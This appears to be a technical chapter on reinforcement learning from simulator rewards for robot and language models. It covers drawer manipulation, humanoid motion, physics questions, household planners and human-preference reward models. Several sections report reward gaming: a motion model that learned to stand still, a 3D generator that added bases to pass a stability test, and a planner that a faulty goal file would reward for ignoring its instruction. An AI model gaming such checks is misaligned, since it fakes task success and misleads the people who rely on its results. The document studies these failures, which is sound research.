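A student can only copy actions that it can determine from its own sensor data. On the drawer task, a teacher with exact handle positions could reach straight for the middle handle. If the arm blocks the student's camera on that path, the student cannot determine whether to aim for the middle handle or the upper one, and minimising the squared error leads it to aim between them. The teacher does not need to move the arm aside for a better view, so the student has no example of doing so.

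### Walking and manipulation

Walking mostly involves one body and the ground, with only a few contacts at a time, and body sensors are often enough for balance. Nearly every action also changes the reward, since even a falling robot moves at some speed. PPO can therefore start from a random network. The same reward works on many kinds of ground, so a designer can add variety by changing the terrain. Shi says rewards are relatively simple to define for walking, but hard to define for dexterous hands and for robots that handle objects while walking.

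In manipulation, the outcome depends on how the robot touches objects. An arm moving at random almost never hooks a drawer handle, and a few millimetres can determine whether a finger catches behind the handle or slides off. A small error in simulated friction or shape can therefore turn a success into a failure. Simulating contacts also takes computing time, and a hand may touch an object in many places.

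Cloth, cables and dough are harder still. An engine needs only two numbers to represent how far two drawers are open, but it typically represents a towel, which can bend anywhere, as a mesh of hundreds or thousands of points. Any of these points may touch the table, the gripper or another part of the towel. Measuring a real towel's stiffness is also difficult, and a success test can't determine whether the towel is folded by checking a single variable.

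Camera input increases the computation and memory needed for training. The simulated arm used by Liu and colleagues receives a 640 × 480 colour image at every step, which is 921,600 numbers, whereas a walking robot may need only a few dozen joint readings. The simulator has to render an image for every copy of the scene, and the network that interprets the images takes up memory that could have held more copies. Training needed 44.4 GB of graphics memory when the policy and value network shared most of their layers. With a separate value network, it needed 81.3 GB and ran 35 per cent slower.

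### Where the first successes come from

Random movement rarely succeeds, so a vision-language-action model usually learns from demonstrations before it practises in simulation. Engineers pretrain it on large collections of robot demonstrations and then fine-tune it on examples of the target tasks. In simulation, it receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Its first successes are variations on the demonstrated behaviour that arise from randomness in its choice of actions, and reward training makes them more frequent.

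Li and colleagues tested how much this depends on the demonstrations. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs several actions at once, on five tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Demonstrations per task | Success before reward training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Despite its extensive pretraining, the model never succeeded without task demonstrations. Every rollout received a reward of 0, so GRPO could not improve it. GRPO also helped little when the initial success rate was just above zero. On picking up two bottles, it raised the success rate from 1.2 to 4.3 per cent for the policy trained on 100 demonstrations, and from 29.7 to 68.3 per cent for the policy trained on 1,000.

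Easier tasks need far fewer examples. Chen and colleagues started the π0.5 model with 40 demonstrations for 40 tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark in which one arm follows written instructions, and found this was the minimum for at least some success on every task. Partial credit can also help. On pick-and-place tasks in the ManiSkill simulator, Chen and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for grasping the correct object, partly to discourage the arm from throwing things. Liu and colleagues added the same bonus. *SRPO* (2025) uses dense rewards throughout, on the grounds that success-only rewards waste the information in failed rollouts.

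Another approach is to make the policy explore more. Li and colleagues discarded any group of eight rollouts that all succeeded or all failed, made action choices more random, and raised the clipping limit so that a good action could become 1.28 times as likely, up from 1.2. Each change improved results on LIBERO's long tasks by 10 to 15 per cent. The team also dropped the KL penalty to save memory and allow more exploration. The benefit of discarding groups with identical outcomes seems to vary. Zang and colleagues found that it largely prevented a collapse in one set-up but did much less in two others.

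### Crediting action tokens

PPO and GRPO make actions more or less probable, so they require the probability of each action taken. Some models choose actions from a fixed set of tokens, which gives a probability for each choice. Others predict an action's numerical values directly by regression, as *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains, and this gives no probabilities. The official OpenVLA-OFT is a regression model, so Li and colleagues changed it to output tokens and repeated the supervised fine-tuning.

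OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and has one token per bin. An arm action takes seven tokens, which cover position, rotation and the gripper. On LIBERO, Li and colleagues' model outputs eight actions per decision, or 56 tokens, and a rollout can last 512 steps, or 64 decisions. A rollout can therefore contain 3,584 tokens but receive only one reward of 0 or 1, and GRPO gives all of those tokens the same advantage.

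PPO can assign credit more finely through its value network. Zang and colleagues found that predicting a value for each action in a chunk consistently gave higher success rates than predicting one value for the whole chunk. Their software can also compute the probability ratio used in PPO's clipping for a token, an action or a chunk. This choice can greatly affect when clipping takes effect. If all 56 tokens in a chunk become 1 per cent more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, far below the limit of 1.2. But the ratio for the whole chunk is $1.01^{56} \approx 1.75$, so clipping at the chunk level would already have removed the incentive to increase it further.

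PPO's finer credit assignment probably explains some of its advantage over GRPO. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on LIBERO and reached a success rate of 97.9 per cent with PPO and 91.5 per cent with GRPO. Zang and colleagues trained OpenVLA on ManiSkill and reached 96.1 per cent with PPO and 84.4 per cent with GRPO. But a single OpenVLA-OFT model trained with GRPO reached 98.1 per cent across 130 LIBERO tasks.

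### Crediting denoising steps

π0 and π0.5 have no action tokens in this sense. They use flow matching, which is closely related to the diffusion method of the drawer policy. Starting from random noise $A^0$, the network repeatedly predicts a direction $v$ and takes a small step in it:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + v\,\delta$$

At $\tau = 1$ the result is a chunk of actions, which the starting noise completely determines. With only a few steps, there is no accurate way to compute the chunk's probability.

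Chen and colleagues' main solution, Flow-SDE, adds some noise at the intermediate steps and corrects the direction so that, in theory, the overall distribution of actions stays the same. Each noisy step is then a draw from a normal distribution,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\tau,\ \sigma_\tau^2\,\delta\, I),$$

whose probability is easy to calculate. Here $\mu_\tau$ is where the step would have gone without the new noise, and $\sigma_\tau$ sets how much noise there is.

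The method treats each denoising step as a small decision within the robot's larger one. The reward comes only after the arm has performed the finished actions. If the noise shifts the gripper's path 2 mm to the left and the rollout goes better than expected, the update moves $\mu_\tau$ towards the shifted path. Crediting every step makes the chain of decisions several times longer. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise at one randomly chosen step per robot decision and credit only that step, which doubled the training speed. Their alternative, Flow-Noise, trains an extra network to set the amount of noise and credits the whole denoising sequence together. The two methods gave similar results.

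More noise makes the policy worse at first but gives it more to learn from. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, π0 initially succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time without noise and 46.6 per cent at the highest noise level tested. After 100 updates, the policy trained with the most noise reached 98.1 per cent in noise-free tests, while the one trained with the least reached 73.1 per cent. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the noise on during testing too, because its goal is a policy that never stops training.

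### Results in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

The table gives success rates in per cent. "Before" means after supervised fine-tuning but before reward training. The unfamiliar conditions include new objects, textures, instructions and starting positions.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Before | After | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0 | 99.1 | |
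| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO, 1 demonstration per task | 48.9 | 96.9 | |
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 38.3 | 68.8 | |
| Zang and colleagues | OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 53.9 | 96.1 | 39.1 → 81.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | 77.1 | 98.3 | |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5, ManiSkill | 40.1 | 90.9 | 26.4 → 49.3 |

Some, but not all, of the improvement clearly carries over to unfamiliar conditions. π0.5 had its weakest results in scenes with a distractor, much like the second drawer in the drawer task. With two familiar objects on the table and an instruction to move one of them, its success rate rose from 28.2 to only 49.5 per cent. Training did not include such scenes, so learning to tell the named object from another would have earned the policy little extra reward.

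Completely new tasks are even harder. Chen and colleagues trained on 45 tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and tested on five others, where success fluctuated without clearly improving. Li and colleagues trained on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO group and tested on the tenth, and success on the held-out task increased in all nine of their tests. The LIBERO tasks are probably more alike than the MetaWorld tasks, which would explain much of the difference.

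### Compared with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues also used the same nine tests to compare reward training with training on more demonstrations. Starting from the same model, they trained one copy on rewards and another on 450 further demonstrations of the nine training tasks. Both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on those tasks. On one held-out spatial task, reward training raised success from 43.3 to 71.8 per cent, while demonstration training lowered it by 10 points. Demonstration training also lowered success on most of the other held-out tasks, often to zero. The one exception was putting milk in a basket, where demonstrations raised success by 16.8 points and rewards by 16.4.

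On familiar LIBERO tasks, training on a few demonstrations and then on rewards worked better than training on a full set of demonstrations. Li and colleagues' model reached a 96.9 per cent success rate with one demonstration per task plus rewards, compared with 91.0 per cent with 50 demonstrations alone. π0.5 reached 98.3 per cent with 40 demonstrations plus rewards, compared with 96.9 per cent with the full dataset of 1,692. The second gap is small, so the main benefit for π0.5 is that people have to record far fewer demonstrations.

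Zang and colleagues' ManiSkill results include no such comparison, but Liu and colleagues, whose test design they reused, made one. They trained OpenVLA on up to 64,000 demonstrations and found that performance levelled off at about 16,000. Reward training matched that level in familiar conditions and did 42.6 per cent better with unseen objects and tables. Its advantage was largest when the starting positions were new or the object moved during the attempt. The policy had learned through practice to recover from missed grasps, which the demonstrations did not contain. However, a motion planner had produced those demonstrations, and human ones that included some mistakes and corrections might have narrowed the gap. Reward training also takes a lot of resources, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice as one between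 robustness and lower resource use in training.

Reward training had no advantage over demonstrations for visual changes such as new textures. Chen and colleagues updated only the 300 million parameters that generate actions, out of 3.3 billion, and suspect that freezing the part of the model that processes images limited their visual results. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) adds objectives to PPO to improve visual robustness. Across new textures, lighting, target positions and clutter, the added objectives raised OpenVLA's average success from 77.9 per cent with plain PPO to 87.0 per cent, and π0.5's from 46.3 to 62.9 per cent.

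Training on simulator rewards can also produce methods that appear in no demonstration. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, lifted it and put it down, but Li and colleagues' trained policy pushed it across the table. The success test checks only where the can ends up, so both methods earn a reward of 1. Pushing is harmless with a can but might spill a full glass of water.

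### What the simulator saves and what people still build

Simulator rewards save a great deal of human time. Chen and colleagues' LIBERO runs collect the equivalent of 512 full-length rollouts per round for 500 rounds, or 256,000 attempts. At a minute per video, a person would need about 4,270 hours to label them, which is more than two years of full-time work. Long and colleagues note that simulation also avoids the cost and risk of experimenting on real hardware. Simulation can supply the demonstrations too, because a motion planner can use objects' exact positions to compute a path for the arm. Chen and colleagues started their ManiSkill training with 16,384 demonstrations made this way.

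People still have to build the simulated world. Once the parts exist, combining them takes almost no work. Chen and colleagues' ManiSkill training has 4,352 pick-and-place combinations made from just 16 objects, 17 receptacles and 16 tables. But each new object needs a shape, a mass, a friction setting and an appearance, and a drawer also needs a rail, a handle and a limit on how far it slides. Liu and colleagues saved some of this work by taking objects from public libraries such as Objaverse and making new table surfaces with image generators. RoboTwin 2.0 offers 731 objects and varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of instructions. AI agents now build some scenes too, and *Physical AI* has a section on this practice.

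Resets run automatically, but someone has to set the range of starting positions. For the drawer task, the upper drawer must start partly open and the middle one shut, with the arm within reach of both. Too little variation in the starting positions may let the policy memorise one movement, while too much will make some attempts impossible.

Each task also needs a success test, and designers must choose when to apply it. Zang and colleagues train for success at any moment in the rollout, so an arm that opened the middle drawer and then nudged it shut would pass a test like theirs but fail the drawer rule.

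## Training language models on simulator results

A simulator can also test what a language model writes. The vision-language-action models described above output motor commands, which the simulator runs directly. A language model may instead output a motion for a humanoid robot, an answer to a mechanics question or a plan with steps such as "open the basket". Software first converts this output into a form that can be tested, and the test result becomes the reward.

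A physical test can show that an output works, but not that it matches the request. A robot that stands still when told to wave will pass any test of balance. Each kind of training therefore needs a second component that relates the output to the request.

| Output | Physical or logical test | Link to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid motion | A controller can follow it without falling | Networks that compare the motion with the text or with a human recording |
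| 3D object made from a picture | It stays upright | A penalty for moving far from the original generator |
| Answer to a mechanics question | It is within 5 per cent of the simulated value | The question and the answer come from the same scene |
| Household plan | Every step is possible and the goal holds at the end | A goal file |

### Motions for a humanoid

Most models that turn text into human motion come from computer graphics, where it matters little if a foot slides or sinks slightly into the floor. The same faults can make a robot fall. In *RL from Physical Feedback*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-motion model based on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to generate motions that a Unitree G1 humanoid can perform. Computing the physical part of the reward takes four steps.

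1. The language model reads a description and writes a sequence of motion tokens. Each token stands for a pattern of body movement, and a decoder converts the sequence into human poses.
2. An optimiser adapts the poses to the robot's proportions by matching 14 body parts, such as the knees, elbows and head.
3. A fixed controller tries to follow the adapted motion on a simulated G1 in IsaacGym. Yue and colleagues had trained it beforehand on recorded human motion, using the teacher–student method.
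4. The reward is 1 if the robot follows the whole motion, and 0 if it loses its balance or strays too far. In the tests, too far meant an average of more than 0.5 metres at any moment.

GRPO then compares 20 motions for the same description. A second reward term measures whether the motion matches the description's meaning. It uses a text encoder and a motion encoder, trained together so that a matching description and motion get similar codes. Yue and colleagues tried comparing the generated motion with the text and with the human recording paired with it. Tracking has a weight of 10 in the reward, and this second term has a weight of 2.

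The table gives the share of motions the robot tracked successfully on two collections of recorded motion, CMU and AMASS. Top-1 retrieval is how often the correct motion ranks first when a program searches for the one that best matches a text. Real AMASS recordings score only 0.37 on this measure.

| Training | CMU, IsaacGym | CMU, MuJoCo | AMASS, IsaacGym | AMASS, MuJoCo | AMASS, top-1 retrieval |
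|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Imitating all recordings | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Imitating trackable recordings only | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Rewards, compared with recording | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Rewards, compared with text | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Rewards, no check on meaning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

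Reward training worked much better than imitation, even when the model imitated only motions the controller could follow. The tracking reward was responsible for the improvement, since success on CMU was only 0.32 when Yue and colleagues removed it but kept the check on meaning.

In the last row, the physical test is the only reward. Standing still passes this test for every description, and the model learned to produce mostly standing motions. Anyone who looked only at the physical results would probably have chosen this version, because it has the highest success rate on AMASS and does almost as well in MuJoCo.

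The versions that still follow the text lose 20 to 36 percentage points in MuJoCo, while the pretrained model loses at most 3. Part of their improvement therefore seems to depend on details of the simulator that supplied the reward.

The motions also became less realistic overall. Fréchet inception distance measures how far the generated motions, as a group, are from real ones, so lower is better. On AMASS it rose from 1.79 to 3.34 with the recording-based check, and to 41.97 with no check. Retrieval is not a fully independent test of meaning, because it relies on learned text and motion encoders much like those in the reward.

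The reward also depends on what the controller can do, so a cartwheel that the G1 is physically capable of earns 0 if this controller cannot follow it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed controller, trained on a limited dataset, restricts the method, and suggest training it together with the motion model. The result does not depend on one particular controller, though. When the rewards came from a different controller, PHC, the original controller could still follow 91 per cent of the resulting CMU motions in IsaacGym.

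### Preference pairs without a rater

A simulator can also supply the preference labels that people provide in RLHF. *DSO* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) used simulated stability to train TRELLIS, a network that turns a picture into a 3D object. TRELLIS is not a language model, but the training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was developed for language models. DPO trains a generator directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, without first fitting a reward model.

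TRELLIS generated four objects for each picture, 312,000 in total. In MuJoCo, each object started upright on flat ground and was labeled "stable" if it came to rest tilted by less than 20 degrees. Each preference pair consisted of a stable and an unstable object from the same picture. All the simulation took place before training, because converting and simulating new objects during reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation.

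On 780 test pictures, DPO raised the share of stable objects from 85.1 to 95.1 per cent, and a variant that uses the labels without pairing them raised it to 99.0 per cent. Training only on the stable objects gave 89.5 per cent, so the unstable examples also helped.

These labels don't measure whether the object matches the picture, so a cube would always pass. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the original generator, which kept the shapes faithful in the main runs. But with much longer training, the model began adding a flat base under its objects that kept them from toppling. The base passes the test for the same reason as the motionless humanoid.

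### Answers to physics questions

A simulator can also generate exam questions together with their answers. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Sim2Reason. MuJoCo first runs a simulated scene. The language model then reads a description of the scene and calculates a numerical answer, but never acts in the scene itself.

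A program builds the scenes from parts at three levels. A body is a single object, such as a block with a certain mass. An entity is a group of bodies joined in a physically sensible way, such as a mass hanging from a pulley, with fixed points where other entities can attach. A scene is a random selection of connected entities. These levels rule out nonsensical arrangements, such as a prism balanced on a block, but still allow new combinations of pulleys, springs and rotating parts. Each part has a sentence template, so the program can describe any scene it builds.

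MuJoCo then records quantities such as velocity, acceleration and string tension. Sometimes a block hits a pulley or falls off its slope, and the motion after that no longer fits the description. The program cuts the recording where acceleration jumps to at least five standard deviations from the local average. It then picks a body, a quantity and a time, and generates a question about the value, such as the velocity of block A after 3 seconds.

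An answer earns a positive reward if it is within 5 per cent of the recorded value, and nothing otherwise. If MuJoCo recorded 4.00 metres per second, anything from 3.80 to 4.20 counts as correct. The tolerance allows for numerical error in the simulator.

A model can use incorrect physics and still give a number in that range. For example, if a block slides down a movable wedge, a model might treat the two as one body with their combined mass and still get the right answer. Training would then reinforce the mistake. To find such questions, the program reruns the scene with one entity removed or one joint fixed in place at a time. If the answer stays the same in any of these versions, it does not depend on the whole scene, and the program discards the question. This removes about 15 per cent of the questions.

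The filter made a large difference for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its score on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 5.7 to 7.1 per cent without the filter and to 13.2 per cent with it. The test has only 77 problems, so the 6-point difference equals about five problems.

The filter improves the questions, but the reward still depends only on the final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages models to guess and then verify, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derived answer. The paper proposes penalising bad methods during training, but it does not test whether the reward causes the behaviour.

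The larger Qwen2.5-32B improved from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent on the Olympiad problems after training on about 6,400 simulated questions. Its score on JEEBench, drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam, rose from 34.4 to 52.3 per cent. Supervised training on 200,000 solutions written by stronger models lowered the Olympiad score to 15.9 per cent, which Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute to the model moving too far from its starting point and forgetting general skills.

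Simulated questions were about as useful as real ones. Qwen3-30B scored 40.0 per cent after training on simulated questions, compared with 38.6 per cent for Prime P1 30B, which was trained on more than 5,000 curated physics problems. The gap is equal to about one Olympiad problem. Training on simulated questions also helped with some physics that the scene generator did not cover. Qwen2.5-32B solved a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star in none of eight attempts before training and in four of eight after.

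All of these models are small. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger at physics and can do research-level calculations, so the scores mainly show what simulated questions can add to a weak model. The training improves a model's reasoning about physics, such as calculating the force needed to open a drawer, but does not teach it to open the drawer.

A model can also use the simulator while it works on a problem. *PhysMent* (2026) gives a model 26 tools for running simulations and taking measurements, to study how the model uses them. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried having models write their own simulations, but the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong.

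### Plans that the model acts out

A language model can suggest a sensible household plan without knowing the rules of the particular house. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that keeps trying to put a tomato and a lettuce on the same cutting board, in a game where each board holds one item. The paper's method, TWOSOME, corrects such mistakes by letting the model, LLaMA-7B, act and training it with PPO on the results. It was an early example of this approach.

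TWOSOME does not let the model write freely, since a small model often names actions that do not exist. Instead, it has the model score every available action by the probability of the phrase that describes it. Longer phrases are at a disadvantage because each extra word multiplies in another probability below 1. If every word had a probability of 0.5, "serve the dish" would get 0.125 and "pick up the tomato" only 0.0625. TWOSOME therefore divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of words:

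$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \frac{\log P(a)}{W_a}$$

The two phrases now get the same score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities of choosing each action.

In one task in VirtualHome, a simulated house, the agent has to take chips and milk to the living room, turn on the television and sit down. It cannot press the button with both hands full, so it must first put something on the coffee table. The model learned to do this with only a reward of 1 for finishing the whole task. An agent trained only to heat a pancake also completed the television task in 97 per cent of tests, whereas the untrained model could barely do it.

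Scoring every action means that each decision takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues note that training a small network from scratch is far faster and takes far less computation. However, a small network cannot process an instruction for a new task.

### Rewards for longer plans

More recent planners take camera images as input and write out their reasoning before each action. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on two benchmarks. EB-Manipulation uses a simulated arm, and EB-ALFRED consists of household tasks such as cleaning, heating and putting away objects. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), EB-ALFRED has 300 test tasks in six equal groups, and the long-horizon tasks typically take more than 15 steps.

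The model first learned from demonstrations, with reasoning added to every step, and from questions about the simulated environment. It then practised with PPO, using a reward with three parts:

$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{success}} + r_t^{\mathrm{subgoal}} + r_t^{\mathrm{behaviour}}$$

The agent receives the success reward at the end and a subgoal reward the first time it meets each of the task's conditions, so it cannot collect a subgoal reward again by undoing and redoing a step. For household tasks, the behaviour term penalises impossible actions, such as picking up an object with a full hand. For the arm, it compares the model's written description of the scene with the simulator's data, so the reward depends on part of the model's reasoning as well as its action.

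Reinforcement learning raised average success from 56.0 to 65.2 per cent on EB-ALFRED and from 40.0 to 48.3 per cent on EB-Manipulation. Without the supervised stage beforehand, the model scored 0 on both even after reinforcement learning.

The model was trained on tasks from three groups of EB-ALFRED, and the table gives average success on two other groups. The table also includes two earlier methods, RL4VLM and VAGEN, which started from the same supervised model.

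| Training after the supervised stage | Success on unpractised groups |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| PPO with the success reward only | 46% |
| PPO with all rewards, credit for each token | 48% |
| PPO with all rewards, credit for each turn | 60% |
| RL4VLM | 30% |
| VAGEN | 33% |

Reward training did not always improve success on unfamiliar tasks. Training with only the success reward made almost no difference, and the two earlier methods made the model considerably worse at these tasks, although both improved its success on the groups it practised. The gain required both the extra rewards and the way of assigning credit. The extra rewards helped much less on EB-Manipulation, adding only 2.1 points, probably because its tasks are shorter.

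With credit for each turn, the model's reasoning and action share a single advantage. Finer credit generally helped vision-language-action models. The difference is probably that each motor command in a chunk moves the arm, whereas a word of reasoning doesn't affect the scene until the model has chosen an action.

Demonstrations are less important when a model already succeeds occasionally. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) applied GRPO directly to an untrained vision-language agent. Success rose from 13.5 to 80.4 per cent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 1.6 to 81.3 per cent on EzPoints, a card game. Both environments are much simpler than a house.

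Simulators can also help with planning in other ways. *SEEA-R1* (2025) uses tree search during training, so the agent explores several possible continuations of a plan. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) runs each generated supervised example in the OmniGibson simulator and rejects those whose labelled outcome differs from the simulated one.

### A symbolic checker

Reinforcement learning requires grading many plans. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* that full simulation is too slow for this, and they replace it with a program that uses logic to check each plan in milliseconds. Each training batch has 256 plans, eight for each of 32 tasks. At 4 milliseconds per plan, checking a batch takes about a second. A simulator that took a minute per plan would take more than four hours, unless many copies ran in parallel.

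Comparing each plan with a reference takes even less computation. *RoboGPT-R1* (2025) rewards a planner for using the correct format and for the length of the longest sequence of actions its plan shares with the reference. But this method penalizes working plans that differ from the reference, and it may only slightly penalize a plan that omits an essential step.

The symbolic checker avoids both problems by tracking facts. It starts from a file in BDDL, a language for describing household tasks. The file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, such as "the candle is on the table", and the facts that must hold at the end. Each of the checker's 34 actions has preconditions and effects. For example, placing a candle in a basket requires the basket to be open, and afterward the candle is inside it.

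If a plan tries to put the candle into a closed basket, the checker records an error and carries on, so it can find every problem in the plan. A plan passes the strict test if it meets the whole goal without errors. If $g$ is the fraction of the goal that the plan achieves, the main reward is

$$R = -0.5 + 2.5\,g - 1_{\mathrm{error}} + 0.5 \cdot 1_{g=1}$$

where $1_{\mathrm{error}}$ is 1 if the plan has any errors and $1_{g=1}$ is 1 if it achieves the whole goal.

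| Plan | Fraction of goal | Errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and valid | 1 | No | 2.5 |
| Complete, with an impossible step | 1 | Yes | 1.5 |
| Nearly complete and valid | 0.8 | No | 1.5 |
| Half complete, with an impossible step | 0.5 | Yes | −0.25 |
| Achieves nothing | 0 | No | −0.5 |

The graded part gives the model something to learn from when no plan is complete. Shi and colleagues also wanted to stop the model from attempting less in order to avoid errors. The formula mostly prevents this, but a plan with an error still has to achieve more than 40 per cent of the goal to score higher than an empty plan.

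The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in two stages. First, a larger model wrote several plans for each task, and Qwen3-8B learned from the shortest one that passed the strict test. This raised its pass rate from 77.3 to 92.3 per cent on a test set from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday activities. Reinforcement learning with the checker's reward then raised it to 96.2 per cent.

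A further reward for short responses, given only to plans that pass, brought the rate to 97.3 per cent and cut the average response from 999 tokens to 207. The shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on other problems, from 37.8 to 30.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam.

Much larger models from the first half of 2026 scored slightly lower on the same test without any training for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 93.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 92.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.1 per cent. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained with this checker and its set of actions. Shi and colleagues also used the test set to monitor the reinforcement learning, so 97.3 per cent may be slightly too high. On a second set of 100 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 97.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 97.0 per cent and the small model 94.0 per cent.

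The checker is fast because it doesn't simulate physics. For the drawer task, it would pass the plan "go to the drawers, open the middle drawer" and catch the mistake if the plan named the upper drawer instead. But it would not detect an arm that reached for the middle handle and hooked the upper one. Shi and colleagues intend the planner to direct a separate controller that performs the movements, so the controller would still need its own reward.

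The checker also depends entirely on the goal file. Shi and colleagues built a system that writes these files from videos and task descriptions, and tested it on 50 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks. The checker could load all 50 files, but a language model that reviewed their content accepted only 37. The benchmark's official files have faults too. GPT-5.4 compared each generated file with the official one and judged the generated file closer to the written instruction in 32 cases.

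In one of these tasks, the instruction is to take three Easter eggs out of a basket and place them on the lawn next to a single tree. The official goal, however, requires two eggs next to the tree and the third next to a shrub. It has four main conditions, which are the positions of the three eggs and the basket. Unless the shrub happened to be beside the tree, a planner graded on this goal could meet at most three of them by following the instruction, and would earn no more than 1.375. It would earn 2.5 by putting the third egg next to the shrub, so training would teach it to ignore the instruction.

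## Collecting human judgements and turning them into a reward

A written goal can be wrong, like the one that sent the third Easter egg to a shrub, and nobody can write one for a quality such as tidiness. But people can often tell which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned such judgements into a reward for simulated robots, using a loop that much later work has kept.

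1. The current policy makes some rollouts, and software cuts clips of one or two seconds from them.
2. The software picks pairs of clips to show.
3. A rater watches both clips and chooses one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The software stores the answer. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" counts for nothing.
5. As in the RLHF recipe described earlier, a reward model learns from the choices and the policy trains on its scores. The new policy's rollouts then supply the next clips.

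The loop has to keep running because the behaviour changes. On the drawer task, early clips might show only an arm waving in front of the furniture. Nobody can express a preference for the middle drawer over the upper one until the arm starts opening drawers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the rallies never ended.

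### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the clip's reward $R$ is their sum. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two such rewards into the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

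Suppose that in clip A the gripper hooks the middle handle and pulls, while in clip B it hovers in front of the drawers. If the reward model gives them rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, so it is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the rater picks A and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, which widens the gap between the two rewards if the rater picked A and narrows it if the rater picked B. The gradient with respect to the gap is nearly three times as large when the rater picks B.

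The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two clips' rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent as rewards of 2 and 1. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled them to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. Unlike a task-completion signal, where 1 means that the drawer is open, a learned reward of 2 means only that raters would probably prefer the clip to one that scores 1.

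A single slip can also produce a large loss under the plain formula. If two rewards differ by 8 and the rater presses the wrong key, the loss is about 8, as much as 25 answers with a loss of 0.31 each. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5 per cent, so the loss for a slip never exceeds 3.

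### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks in MuJoCo, including hopping, walking, swimming, reaching for a point and balancing a pendulum. For each task, raters made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or 35 to 58 minutes in total. For six of the tasks, the raters were contractors who did not know the environments or the algorithm. One of the researchers rated the other two.

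With 700 human labels, training on the learned reward came close to training on the programmed reward in all eight tasks, though it was less stable. To separate the effect of the method from that of the raters, the researchers also ran it with artificial labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher programmed reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as artificial ones to equally useful, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The researchers had told raters to prioritise standing upright, and this guided learning better than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright. These comparisons are rough, because the curves for human labels come from a single run per task, while the others average five runs.

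With 1,400 artificial labels, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the programmed reward that had produced the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. A reward model assigns some reward to any behaviour that usually comes before success, much as a designer's potential function does.

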